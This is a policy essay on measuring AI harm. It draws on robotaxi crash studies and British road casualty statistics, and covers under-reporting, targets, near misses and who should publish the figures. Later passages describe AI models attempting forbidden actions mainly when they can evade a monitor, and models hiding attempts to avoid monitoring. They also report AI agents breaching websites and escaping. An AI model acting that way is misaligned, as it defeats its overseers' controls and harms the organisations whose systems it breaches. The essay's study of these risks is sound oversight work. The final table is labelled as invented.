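Because there are no official rates, researchers take the robotaxis' crashes from the reports to NHTSA, the miles from the company, and the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same cities. The newest results still favour robotaxis. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reported on a study that found them safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix. But a wide gap can partly reflect bad human driving, because if robotaxis crashed equally often in two cities, the gap would be wider in the one where people drove worse.

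Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared three outcomes with benchmarks for human drivers: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an air bag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's rate was lower for all three, and 85% lower for the last. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash they examined was significantly more common for Waymo.

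University researchers without access to mileage data have to use a different study design. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human drivers in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles did better in most situations but appeared to do worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. This method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it includes only vehicles that crashed, so it cannot show how often either group crashes per mile.

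### Correcting for crashes the police never record

Robotaxi companies report nearly all their injury crashes, but many human drivers never report theirs to the police. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* (Swedler, Ali and colleagues, 2024) explains that the national sample NHTSA uses for non-fatal crashes covers only police-reported crashes. Comparing the companies' reports directly with this sample would make human drivers look safer than they are.

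Waymo's researchers correct the benchmark for injury crashes with an estimate from NHTSA that police have no record of 32% of them:

corrected human rate = recorded human rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This raises the human rate by 47%. The table shows how much difference that makes to a comparison.

| Robotaxi rate compared with the corrected human rate | Compared with the recorded human rate |
|---|---|
| 96% lower | 94% lower |
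| 80% lower | 71% lower |
| 50% lower | 26% lower |
| 32% lower | The same |
| 20% lower | 18% higher |

The correction barely changes the finding on intersections, and an advantage of 80% would remain large. But without the correction, a system that was only 20% better than people would look worse than them. The correction will therefore matter more for companies whose systems are closer to human performance than Waymo's.

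The 32% is also a national average. If police in San Francisco attend fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, the correction there should be larger. The 32% could also be too large for a robotaxi comparison if companies and police define injuries differently. In the Atlanta crash, the company had to report a passenger's allegation of a moderate injury without verifying it, whereas police figures include an injury only if an officer records it.

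Kusano and colleagues make no such correction for air bag deployments and serious injuries, which police are much more likely to record. Because the advantage also appears in those outcomes, the correction cannot explain it. Insurance claims provide another check, since people who do not report a crash to the police may still file a claim. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers.

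### What critics object to

Critics say that robotaxis have driven on easier roads than people do. A company chooses its cities and streets, and for years Waymo carried few passengers on freeways. Kusano and colleagues partly address this by matching the benchmark to the same types of road and vehicle in the same areas, but they cannot match some factors, such as how often people drive in heavy rain.

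The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and badly maintained cars. Including them is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries in a city, because robotaxis share the streets with those drivers. The benchmark is less useful to a sober person with a new car who wants to know whether taking a robotaxi would be safer than driving.

Severity raises two further problems. Robotaxis often travel empty, so a crash may injure fewer people simply because fewer people are inside. Air bag deployments are a fairer measure because they depend less on the number of occupants. The mileage is also too low to conclude much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence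 that its death rate was lower.

The objection about authorship is harder to dismiss, because Waymo's employees chose the benchmarks and the outcomes, and the company supplied the mileage. Waymo can reply that its crash reports are public, that it faces fines for leaving any out, and that other researchers can repeat the calculation with different benchmarks. But they would still have to use Waymo's mileage, and no federal report provides a figure to check it against. If the mileage were exaggerated, every crash rate in the study would be too low. The differences are so large that I think such errors are very unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but the evidence applies to Waymo and not to automated driving in general.

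Driver assistance is much harder to compare with ordinary driving. People choose when to turn it on, often on easy roads, and take over when it performs poorly, so a low crash rate partly reflects the driver's choices and reactions. A fair comparison would need mileage data with the system on and off, for the same drivers on the same kinds of road.

### Automation on police crash forms

Police could in principle provide a count of automated vehicle crashes that does not depend on the companies. Since its 2017 edition, the federal guideline for crash forms has included fields for which driving automation the vehicle had and which was engaged at the time of the crash. The guideline is voluntary, so each state decides whether to adopt the fields and how to word them.

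The answers are likely to be good for robotaxis, because the officer finds a car with a company's name on it and nobody in the driver's seat, but poor for driver assistance, because the officer usually has to ask the driver. The driver may be unconscious, may not know which features were on, or may want to blame the car. Data from the vehicle may not resolve this either. NHTSA says that many driver assistance systems have limited ability to record whether they were engaged.

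NHTSA could measure how often police miss automation by matching police records to company reports of the same crashes. This would be much easier for NHTSA than for outsiders, because it has the exact dates and full vehicle identification numbers, while outsiders see only the month and part of the number. If companies had reported 500 driver assistance crashes in one state and police had recorded automation in 150 of them, police would have identified 30%. Matching would also reveal crashes where police recorded automation but no company filed a report, which the agency could investigate.

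### Software that leaves no wreck

The order's trigger would work well for other AI systems. A regulator could require a chatbot company to report any death or hospital admission that allegedly occurred within, say, 30 days of a user's conversations with the chatbot. The company would not decide whether the chatbot was to blame, just as a carmaker does not decide whether its software caused a crash. Some reports would describe coincidences, which investigators could remove later.

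A car can transmit a signal that its air bag has deployed, whereas a chatbot company may never learn that a user is in hospital. Nearly every chatbot company is therefore like a carmaker that relies on customer complaints to learn of crashes, and the company with the best complaints service would report the most harm.

A duty to report AI incidents should include usage data from the start. NHTSA has collected crash reports for five years without collecting miles driven, and it now argues that adding mileage would change the purpose of the order and increase the reporting burden. An AI regulator that began by collecting only incidents could easily end up making the same argument.

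Most AI systems have no baseline equivalent to the crash rate of human drivers. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. The robotaxi studies do roughly this, because police have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. Nobody has a comparable count of how often people come to harm after asking a search engine or a friend about their medicines. For automated decisions on benefit claims, an agency could create a benchmark by giving a random sample of the same claims to experienced officials who cannot see the software's answers. A separate panel could then check both sets of decisions for errors.

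## Which figures matter for oversight decisions

NHTSA found a fault in Avride's software by examining the crashes, without knowing how far the vehicles had driven. Most oversight decisions need a statistic as well as evidence from individual incidents. Which statistic they need depends on the decision, and an error that would reverse one decision may not matter for another.

| Decision | Figure it needs most | Error that could reverse it |
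|---|---|---|
| Recall or restrict a system | Harm rate for each system | One system's harms are more likely to reach the records than another's |
| Choose which harm to tackle first | Total burden, meaning the number of people harmed and how badly | Harms that people rarely report look small |
| Judge whether a rule worked | Trend under fixed definitions and steady reporting | The recording method or the amount of use changes at the same time as the rule |
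| Set a reporting threshold | Number of harms at each level of severity | Companies grade serious harms as minor ones |
| Decide whether a stronger system may be released | Near misses and tests of safeguards, as well as harm from earlier systems | Officials treat a lack of recorded disasters as proof of safety |

### Restricting a product and choosing priorities

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, have a million users each, and in one year A causes 200 serious harms and B causes 400. If 50% of A's harms are reported to the regulator but only 10% of B's are, the regulator receives 100 reports about A and 40 about B. A regulator who relied on these counts to decide which product to restrict would choose A, the less harmful one.

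A reporting rate of 10% is plausible. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

A has 2.5 times as many reports as B, so B is the more harmful product if A's reporting rate is more than 2.5 times B's. The regulator does not need to know either rate exactly to find out whether it is. Interviews with a few hundred victims might show this even if they gave a poor estimate of both totals.

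Publicity could easily create such a gap. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes "detection bias" in drug research, where one group of patients appears to suffer more side effects because doctors monitor it more closely. If newspapers linked product A to a death, doctors would probably start asking patients about A but not B.

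Now suppose that B has four million users and A still has one million. A causes 200 harms per million users and B causes 100. A is more dangerous to each user, so it is the stronger candidate for a restriction. But B causes twice as much harm in total, so a regulator with enough staff to improve only one company's safeguards might prevent more harm by working on B.

Choosing between different kinds of harm also requires a common unit, which for roads is often money. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) estimates that collisions in 2024 cost £6.9 billion in lost output, £3.1 billion in medical and ambulance care and £264 million in policing. An official who looked only at the cost to public services would see about a third of these three costs combined.

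Money is a less useful measure for AI harms. A bank statement shows what a fraud victim lost, but an unfair rejection by hiring software is hard to price, so a ranking by cost would rank fraud too high. The four trajectories described earlier show whether a harm is growing, not how large it is, so they do not solve this problem either.

### When a better estimate is worth its cost

Learning more about B's reporting rate is useful only if it might change what the regulator does. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to quantify how useful it would be.

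Suppose again that each product has a million users, and that the regulator can restrict only one product. Restricting it would prevent all of its harm for a year. The regulator knows that A causes 200 harms. It thinks there is a 30% chance that B's reporting rate is 10%, in which case B causes 400 harms, and a 70% chance that the rate is 40%, in which case B causes 100. On average B causes 190 harms (0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 100), so without more information the regulator should restrict A.

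| What the regulator learns about B | Harms prevented on average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | – |
| The result of a survey that is right 80% of the time | 234 | 34 |
| The exact truth | 260 | 60 |

If the regulator knew how many harms B causes, it would restrict B when B causes 400 and A otherwise, which would prevent 260 harms on average (0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 200). The survey is worth less than this knowledge because it would sometimes lead the regulator to restrict the wrong product. If the regulator would pay £5,000 to prevent one harm, the survey is worth £170,000, and no study of B's reporting rate could be worth more than £300,000.

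The survey's value also depends on how long the decision lasts. If the restriction stayed in place for three years and nothing else changed, the survey would be worth three times as much. If A caused 500 harms a year, the survey would be worth nothing for this decision, because the regulator would restrict A whatever it learned about B.

The 30% is the weak point, because somebody has to guess it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that expressing every uncertainty as a probability is difficult. But even a rough calculation can rule out a study that costs far more than it could be worth. A statistical office should also add up the value across everyone who would use the estimate, because a survey that is too expensive for one regulator's decision may be worth its cost if five regulators would use it.

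### Judging whether a rule worked

A trend can take years to show whether a safety measure worked. In March 2020 the government published a plan to make England's "smart motorways" safer. These roads use electronic signs and sensors to manage traffic, and some stretches have no permanent hard shoulder. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) monitors National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads. In its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), ORR expects no final conclusions before 2028 about whether the plan led to fewer and shorter stops in live traffic lanes.

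The delay is partly bad luck. The pandemic changed traffic levels, and roadworks to build 151 extra emergency areas temporarily changed how the motorways operated. The government cancelled all new smart motorways in April 2023 without waiting for the evaluation, citing cost and a lack of public confidence.

Tests of the safeguards themselves give quicker answers. In 2025 National Highways tested its sensors for stopped vehicles on 25 stretches of road. The sensors detected 85% of stopped vehicles, against a target of at least 80%, and took an average of 16.2 seconds. The average was 12.9 seconds in 2024, but the company tested only 12 stretches that year, so the sensors may not have become slower. These tests show whether the sensors work, but not whether they prevent injuries.

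After introducing a new rule on suicidal users, an AI regulator could test within weeks how often chatbots recognise someone in danger, and compare hospital data later. AI products change so quickly that the tested model may no longer be in use when the hospital data arrive. Officials could introduce rules about government software in randomly chosen offices first and use the other offices, which have the same forms and definitions, as a comparison group.

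### Setting a reporting threshold

To decide which harms companies must report, a regulator needs to know how many occur at each level of severity. Suppose companies learn of 5 deaths, 45 serious injuries, 250 moderate harms and 700 minor ones in a year. A reporting threshold at "serious" would produce 50 reports, and one at "moderate" would produce 300. A regulator with enough staff to investigate 100 cases a year would probably choose "serious".

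But suppose that 100 of the "moderate" harms were actually severe. The regulator would then miss twice as many severe cases as it saw, and it couldn't tell from the reports because the misgraded cases never reach it. It could find out by asking for a random sample of cases from below the threshold. A sample of 50 of the 250 should contain about 20 that companies had misgraded.

Companies can also exploit a vague threshold. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers took advantage of unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to give NHTSA. Some denied that any defect existed, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified.

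### What road targets show about headline figures

Britain's road safety strategy aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured (KSI) by 65% by 2035, and the number of child KSI casualties by 70%, compared with 2022–24. The trade magazine Highways gives the baseline for people of all ages as 28,925 a year, so the target is about 10,100. The 2025 figure was 3% above the baseline. The Department for Transport warns that it will revise both the historical data and the target every year because of the severity adjustment described earlier.

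The government told National Highways to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured (KSI) on its roads by the end of 2025, compared with the average for 2005–09. National Highways' *NH Road Safety Performance Overview 2024* gives that average as 3,100, which made the target 1,550. Figures in two earlier updates imply slightly higher baselines of about 3,136 (Clarke-Jones, 2023, *Update on National Highways’ safety KPI*) and about 3,114 (Gittens, 2024, *Safety performance on the strategic road network*). In July 2026 the baseline dropped to 2,999.

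The company missed the target, with 1,875 casualties in 2025. That was 39.5% below the old baseline but only 37.5% below the new one. Highways first published the 39.5% figure, then corrected it.

The lower percentage is the right one, because the 2025 count and the new baseline use the same adjustment. The revision also lowered the count for 2024. Gittens (2026), in *August 2026 newsletter*, reports that casualties rose by six in 2025, which implies 1,869 in 2024 instead of the 1,931 published earlier. The reduction by 2024 is therefore about 38% on either set of figures. Readers will be misled only if they compare a new count with an old baseline, and a statistical office can help prevent this by always publishing the count and its matching baseline together.

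The choice of baseline year also affects how ambitious a target sounds. National Highways' next target is a 7.5% cut in casualties by the end of 2031, compared with 2022–24. According to Highways, that is about 4.6% of the 2005–09 baseline, while a consultant working for ORR had suggested a cut of about 10% of the same baseline. The consultant's proposal would prevent more than twice as many casualties, although "10%" and "7.5%" look fairly close when the baselines aren't given.

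National Highways also looks better on casualties per mile driven, which fell in 2025 to the lowest level on record, apart from 2020, because traffic grew. The total number of casualties matters more to hospitals and families, but the rate is fairer to a company that cannot control how much people drive.

### Targets that reward less recording

National Highways cannot meet its target by recording fewer injuries, because the police record them. AI companies would often be recording harm from their own products. Suppose a company contributes to 1,000 serious harms a year and reports 200 of them. If a regulator told it to halve the reported number, it could prevent 500 harms or, at much lower cost, follow up fewer worrying complaints until its reporting rate fell from 20% to 10%.

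A target can also reward an unintended decline in recording. After 1996, the English police figures fell while hospital admissions stayed level. The police figures counted towards a government target, which Gill and colleagues describe as part of an agreement between the transport department and the Treasury. Nobody has shown that police changed their recording to meet the target, but the department would have got credit for the fall either way.

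A target for reducing AI harm should therefore rely on a source that the companies do not control, such as a household survey or a random sample of hospital patients. Company reports would still be useful for finding faults, and a regulator could praise a company for reporting more of them.

### Deaths or serious injuries

Deaths are the most completely recorded road casualties, but there are few of them. In Great Britain, they fell by 64 in 2025, from 1,602 to 1,538. If deaths happen independently, chance would often produce a difference that large even if the risk had not changed. It would produce a difference of more than about 110 in fewer than one in 20 comparisons.

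The number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4% in the same year, according to TRL, which is too much to put down to chance. Highways calculated a rise of 451 from the unrevised 2024 count, which is small enough to be chance, so whether chance can explain the rise depends on which 2024 count is used. Even the larger rise may not mean that more people were hurt, because police may have learned of a larger share of injuries or the severity adjustment may be slightly wrong. Death counts are therefore mainly vulnerable to chance, while injury counts are mainly vulnerable to changes in recording, which a bigger sample does not fix.

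Death figures can also fail to reflect a change in injuries. Zullo and colleagues found that deaths and serious injuries in France both tended to fall between 2010 and 2013, but that serious injuries then rose strongly while deaths stayed fairly stable. This example is uncertain, because their method found a rise in the Rhône that the area's trauma registry did not show.

For AI, the best choice is to publish deaths and serious harms as two separate headline figures. Deaths make up only 5% of the British total for people killed or seriously injured (KSI), so that total hardly shows whether deaths are rising or falling. A count of deaths alone would be too small to guide most decisions about AI, because a rise from 20 confirmed deaths to 30 could easily be chance. It would also leave out nearly all fraud and discrimination.

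### What a clean record can prove

Some of the harms that most worry people about advanced AI have never happened, so there is nothing to count. Doctors face a smaller version of this problem when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3 ÷ n, if n is more than 30.

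The rule comes from the chance of seeing nothing. If each case has a risk p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A surgeon with 1,000 clean operations can rule out a risk above about 3 in 1,000, but not a risk of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a risk above one in a million would take three million clean cases.

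AI systems can reach such numbers quickly, but reaching them doesn't show that disasters will be rare. A chatbot that has held 300 million conversations without contributing to a disaster could still contribute to an average of one per 100 million conversations. At a billion conversations a week, that would mean ten disasters a week.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If only a share r of events reaches the records, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (r × n). With a reporting rate of 10%, the limit for a clean record is ten times as high as with full reporting.

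Independence is an even bigger problem, because a million conversations with one model share the same flaws. If a criminal discovers tomorrow how to get the model's help with a weapon, yesterday's clean record will be of little use. For disasters that depend on a new ability, it may make more sense to count years or model releases, and there have not been many of either. Ten years without a disaster would be consistent with a risk of up to 26% a year. (This uses the exact formula, since 3 ÷ n is too rough for so few cases.)

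That does not mean the risk is 26%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old system has failed 20 times in 10,000 tests, a rate of 0.2%, and a new one has not failed in 1,000 tests. The upper limit for the new system is 0.3%, so a regulator who compared that limit with the old system's 0.2% would keep the old system, although the new one is probably safer.

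The paper recommends being candid instead of conservative, and using all the available information about the risk. That is good advice for surgery, where doctors know a lot about similar operations, but it is harder to follow for advanced AI because experts disagree about how much we can learn from earlier systems. A regulator could calculate the risk using each of several experts' starting assumptions and see whether its decision changes.

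### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but didn't, may be common enough to count. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, and research suggesting that reducing them can also reduce harm. If a type of AI disaster happened once a century on average, with 300 near misses for each one, a regulator would see about three near misses a year. If that rose to nine a year, the regulator could recognize the growing risk long before the first disaster.

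Few organisations collect this information for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. Most of the legal duties described earlier cover only actual harm. The main exception is California's rule on models that deceive their developers.

The objection to relying on near misses is that nobody has shown they predict AI disasters. Wei and Heim say only that near misses may be valuable if AI incidents follow the same proportions as those in healthcare or other industries. An AI agent that nearly deletes a customer's files and one that tries to copy itself to another computer could both count as near misses. A company could halve its number of near misses by fixing the file problem without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

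Another approach is to break a disaster into steps and measure how often each one occurs. Suppose tests show that a model attempts a forbidden action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, that a monitor misses 1 in 100 such attempts, and that a further barrier fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10 million per task. But a model might make its attempts mainly when it can avoid the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the attempts, the risk would be 1 in 200,000, or 50 times higher. Multiplying the rates is only safe if each test includes the conditions under which the other safeguards fail.

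Near misses are still worth collecting if regulators sort them by the kind of disaster they might lead to. A rise in recorded attempts to avoid monitoring is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weaker evidence of safety because the model may have become better at hiding them.

### Current harm and decisions about frontier systems

Experts disagree about whether counts of current harm should influence the release of a more powerful system. One reason to use them is that tests before release miss things. Wei and Heim note that new abilities can appear after a model is in use, and they cite a theory that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. Records of harm also show how a company behaves. If a company took eight months to fix a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, a regulator has reason to doubt that it would quickly fix a fault in a stronger model.

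The case against is that a stronger system may be dangerous in ways earlier ones could not be. A model that cannot help design a weapon will have no recorded weapons harms, however poor its safeguards are. The count would rise only after a more capable model had caused the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. Counts also depend on how many people use a model, so a popular but fairly weak chatbot could have a far worse record than a powerful model that only a few hundred researchers use.

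Both arguments are right about part of the decision. A bad record can justify delaying a release, because it is direct evidence that a company's safeguards have failed. But a regulator cannot justify approving a release by pointing to a good record, because it provides almost no evidence about abilities that earlier systems lacked. To assess those abilities, the regulator has to rely on tests of what the new system can do and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them.

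## Producing, revising and publishing the statistics

Britain's road casualty figures miss most injuries and record the wrong severity for many others, but ministers, campaigners and researchers still rely on them. One reason is that anyone can find out what is wrong with the figures, when the next ones are due and who checks them. Statistics on AI harm will at first be based on worse data, so they will need these safeguards even more.

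### What lets people trust flawed figures

The Department for Transport publishes a quality report on the accuracy, timeliness, cost and confidentiality of its road casualty statistics. In it, the department describes under-reporting as a serious issue and lists the ways records go missing, so critics can start from the department's own account of the faults.

The Department for Transport also announces publication dates in advance, which makes it hard for a minister to delay bad news. When it needed more complete data for the first half of 2020, it moved the release from November to January and gave users plenty of notice. In 2026 it brought its main annual release forward from September to July. Because of the earlier date, some casualty rates rely on estimates until travel survey data arrive.

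The transport secretary, other ministers and their political advisers are among those who see the figures up to 24 hours before publication, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, final annual statistics*. Pont (2024), in *Statistics on Reported road casualties in Great Britain*, a letter from the statistics regulator, complained that this list had grown since the regulator raised the issue in 2019. An office that publishes figures on AI harm should keep its early-access list very short, because a bad figure could move a company's share price.

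### From "in development" to accredited

Pont's letter also ended a six-year trial of adjusted figures for serious injuries. The department had published these figures since 2018 to account for the change in how police grade severity, but labelled them "in development" while it tested the method. The raw counts kept their full official status. Transport Scotland's *Figure A* plots both series and gives the status of each, using the older label "experimental" for the adjusted one.

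The department then asked the regulator to review the adjusted figures. Its staff spoke to users, looked at the method and guidance, and accredited the figures in May 2024. Two years later, the department made the adjusted figures its headline measure of people killed or seriously injured.

It still publishes the raw counts, which are the right figures to use for a police force that has graded injuries the same way throughout the period. A comparison that spans a change of method needs the adjusted figures. Publishing both also lets readers see how large the correction is.

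Wales began the same process in July 2026. The Welsh Government explained the change two weeks before its first adjusted figures came out, labelled them "in development" and published the raw counts too. It will stop revising the older figures once it has enough Welsh data and the yearly changes are minimal. The Department for Transport hopes to freeze its own historical adjustments in 2028, according to its *Road safety data and statistics*.

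A new series on AI harm should carry the "in development" label from the start, and the office should state the conditions for removing it. One condition might be that two independent estimates of the reporting rate roughly agree for three years in a row.

### Provisional, final and closed

The Department for Transport provisionally counted 1,556 road deaths in 2025 and revised this to 1,538 in its final results. The revision lowered the count by 1.2% and changed the reported fall since 2024 from 3% to 4%.

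The revision for 2024 mattered more because it turned a rise in deaths into a fall. The Department for Transport first estimated 1,633 deaths, 1% more than in 2023, but its final figure was 1,602, 1% fewer than in 2023. In its quality report, the department found that final death counts for 2020 to 2022 differed from the provisional ones by 1% or less, in both directions. The revisions for 2024 and 2025 were larger, and both were downward. They hardly affect the trend over a decade, but anyone who wants to know whether deaths rose in the latest year needs the final figure.

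Readers also confuse provisional and final figures. On the day the final results came out, Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) gave the number of deaths as 1,556, which was the provisional figure. A statistical office can make this less likely by printing "provisional" or "final" beside the number as well as in the title.

The Department for Transport does not routinely revise a year's data once they are final, apart from the severity adjustments. Its *Revisions to road casualty statistics* explains that this keeps the baselines for targets steady and gives police forces a firm deadline. The department has started a public log of cases that it would have added or removed if it had known about them in time. Scotland and Wales keep accepting corrections, so their published totals gradually diverge from the department's figures for the same places.

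Ending revisions after seven months would be too early for deaths involving AI, because inquests can take a year or more. An office could revise its death counts annually for three years, but stop revising the much larger counts of fraud and injury after one year.

### A form that changes slowly and products that do not

The latest review of the police collision form began in autumn 2018. Ministers received the recommendations in December 2020, and the first 28 police forces adopted the new form in November 2023. Eight forces had not started using it by May 2025, and that September the department expected some to wait until 2026. During the same period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and hundreds of millions of people began using it.

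Reviews of STATS19 normally happen every five to ten years, and the Department for Transport has set no date for the next one. The department thinks digital systems may eventually allow small changes every year. Until then, requests for changes accumulate, including one for a way to identify electric bicycles. The department's *STATS19 review* (2021) left automated vehicles for a later review because nobody had agreed what information police would receive after a crash.

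There are good reasons to make changes slowly, since each one can break a series and dozens of police forces have to update their software. The reviewers rejected a new field if an officer could not reasonably know the answer, if it added too much work, if the data would be poor or if a better source existed. They turned down ethnicity, despite demand for it, because officers would often have to guess. The same tests would help in choosing questions about AI harms. For example, a doctor cannot reasonably know which version of a model a patient used, so that question belongs on the company's form.

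An AI harm form could combine stability with speed by having two parts:

| Part of the form | What it asks | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Date and place, kind of harm, facts that determine severity, whether AI was involved, the product's name, a reference number | Every five years or more |
| Annex | Type of AI system, what it did, features such as memory or a voice | Every six months |

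The annex should avoid very specific categories. The reviewers gave similar advice about vehicles, so the new police category is "powered personal transporter" rather than "e-scooter".

Each code in the annex needs a start date and an end date, and each record should show which list the person filling it in used. The office also needs a rule for old records. The Department for Transport found it easier to convert answers from the old police form to the new categories than the other way round. A sensible rule would be to convert old records to the new categories, keep the original answer, and write "not separately recorded" where an old category covers several new ones.

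Suppose the 2027 list has one code for chatbots, and the 2028 list splits it into general chatbots and AI companions. Staff record 600 chatbot cases in 2027, then 500 general and 300 companion cases in 2028. The office can report a rise from 600 to 800 but cannot say how many of the 600 involved companions. If the core included the product's name, staff could assign most of the 2027 cases to the new codes.

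People may not use new codes as intended. The new police form dropped "roundabout" from the question about junctions because another question covers it. Officers were supposed to record collisions at roundabouts as not at a junction. But in Derbyshire, the share recorded under "other junction" rose from 1.5% to 11.9%. Checking a few hundred records in the first month after a change would catch most such problems.

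### What governments currently miss

Governments often learn about AI incidents late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics website belonging to Australia's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

Reporting laws have not closed the gap. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition used in California, New York and Illinois.

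In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for extending reporting beyond the largest developers, because openly available models can be dangerous too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Shaffer Shane found in 2024 that Britain's science department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some sector regulators would collect reports, but their reports were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm.

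### One series or many

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) presents arguments for and against a national AI incident database in the United States. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. A single database would also make it easier to spot a fault that appears in hospitals, banks and schools at once.

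Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replies that sweeping requirements would burden companies and could produce information of little use. Thierer also expects the reports to invite lawsuits and would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents. Others might add that AI is too varied for one series, and that a medical regulator understands a misread scan far better than a general office.

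These are strong arguments against using one giant form and against publishing one total, since a number that adds deaths to frauds and wrongly stopped benefits would not help anyone make a decision. They are weaker arguments against a single publication that gives each kind of harm its own row and source.

### Who should publish them

| Possible producer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
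| National statistics office | Independence, and experience with surveys and confidential data | Little expertise in AI |
| AI regulator | Technical staff and legal powers over companies | Companies fear that reports will lead to penalties |
| Sector regulators with a shared AI field | They know their sector and already collect records | Some products, such as AI companions, may have no obvious regulator |
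| International body such as the OECD | Common definitions | No power to demand records |

When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. That was a reasonable response for a regulator, but it may make other companies more reluctant to report doubtful cases.

A ministry responsible for promoting AI would have the opposite problem, because high figures would embarrass it. The Department for Transport publishes credible figures on its own policies, but an outside regulator checks its work.

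Security agencies want different information. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the term covers an AI agent taking significant actions nobody told it to take, in a way that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Such records could warn of serious danger, but they would be of little use for counting the people AI has harmed.

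The national statistics office is the best body to publish the statistics. Sector regulators should send it their records with the shared AI field filled in, and the AI regulator should supply company reports, usage data and technical advice. The OECD could maintain the definitions. International comparisons should probably start with deaths, as comparisons of road casualties do, because countries record injuries too differently to compare.

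### Confidentiality and cost

The Department for Transport treats a collision as a public event, so it releases most of the data. It withholds home postcodes, number plates, breath test results and the suspected causes of individual collisions, which can imply blame. Researchers can apply to use these under licence. Most AI harms happen in private, so an AI harm office should withhold individual records by default and release only what it has checked.

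The body producing the statistics should also be barred from passing a company's report to the regulator or a court. The company would still have its separate legal duty to report to the regulator. Under this rule, statisticians might notice a dangerous product and have to keep quiet about it. An exception for imminent danger to life would cover the worst cases.

The police form has 26 fields for the collision, 22 for each vehicle and 14 for each casualty, so a two-car crash with one injured person needs 84 answers before the officer considers causes. An old estimate of the cost to police and local authorities is £2.6 million a year, about £20 per casualty at current numbers. The American crash reports on automated vehicles cost companies roughly $250 each. At that price, full reports would cost $250,000 for 1,000 serious AI harms but $250 million for a million minor complaints. Companies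 should therefore report every serious harm and only a random sample of minor ones.

Those who fill in the form should also know what it is for. In research for the review of the police form, roadside officers tended to be less aware than office staff of why they were collecting the data. Colleagues who analysed the data thought training and feedback would make it more accurate.

### A specimen release

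All the figures below are invented. The imaginary office publishes them on 24 May 2029 and announces that final results for 2028 will follow on 27 September.

| People harmed, with AI contributing | Recorded in 2027 (final) | Reporting rate, 2027 | Recorded in 2028 (provisional) | Reporting rate, 2028 | Estimated total, 2028 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 31 | Not known | 38 | Not known | At least 38 |
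| Serious illness or injury | 410 | 12% | 640 | 16% | 4,000 (2,500–6,400) |
| Fraud using a cloned voice or image | 2,700 | 18% | 3,000 | 20% | 15,000 (10,600–25,600) |
| Benefits wrongly stopped by software | 900 | 30% | 800 | 40% | 2,000 (1,600–2,700) |

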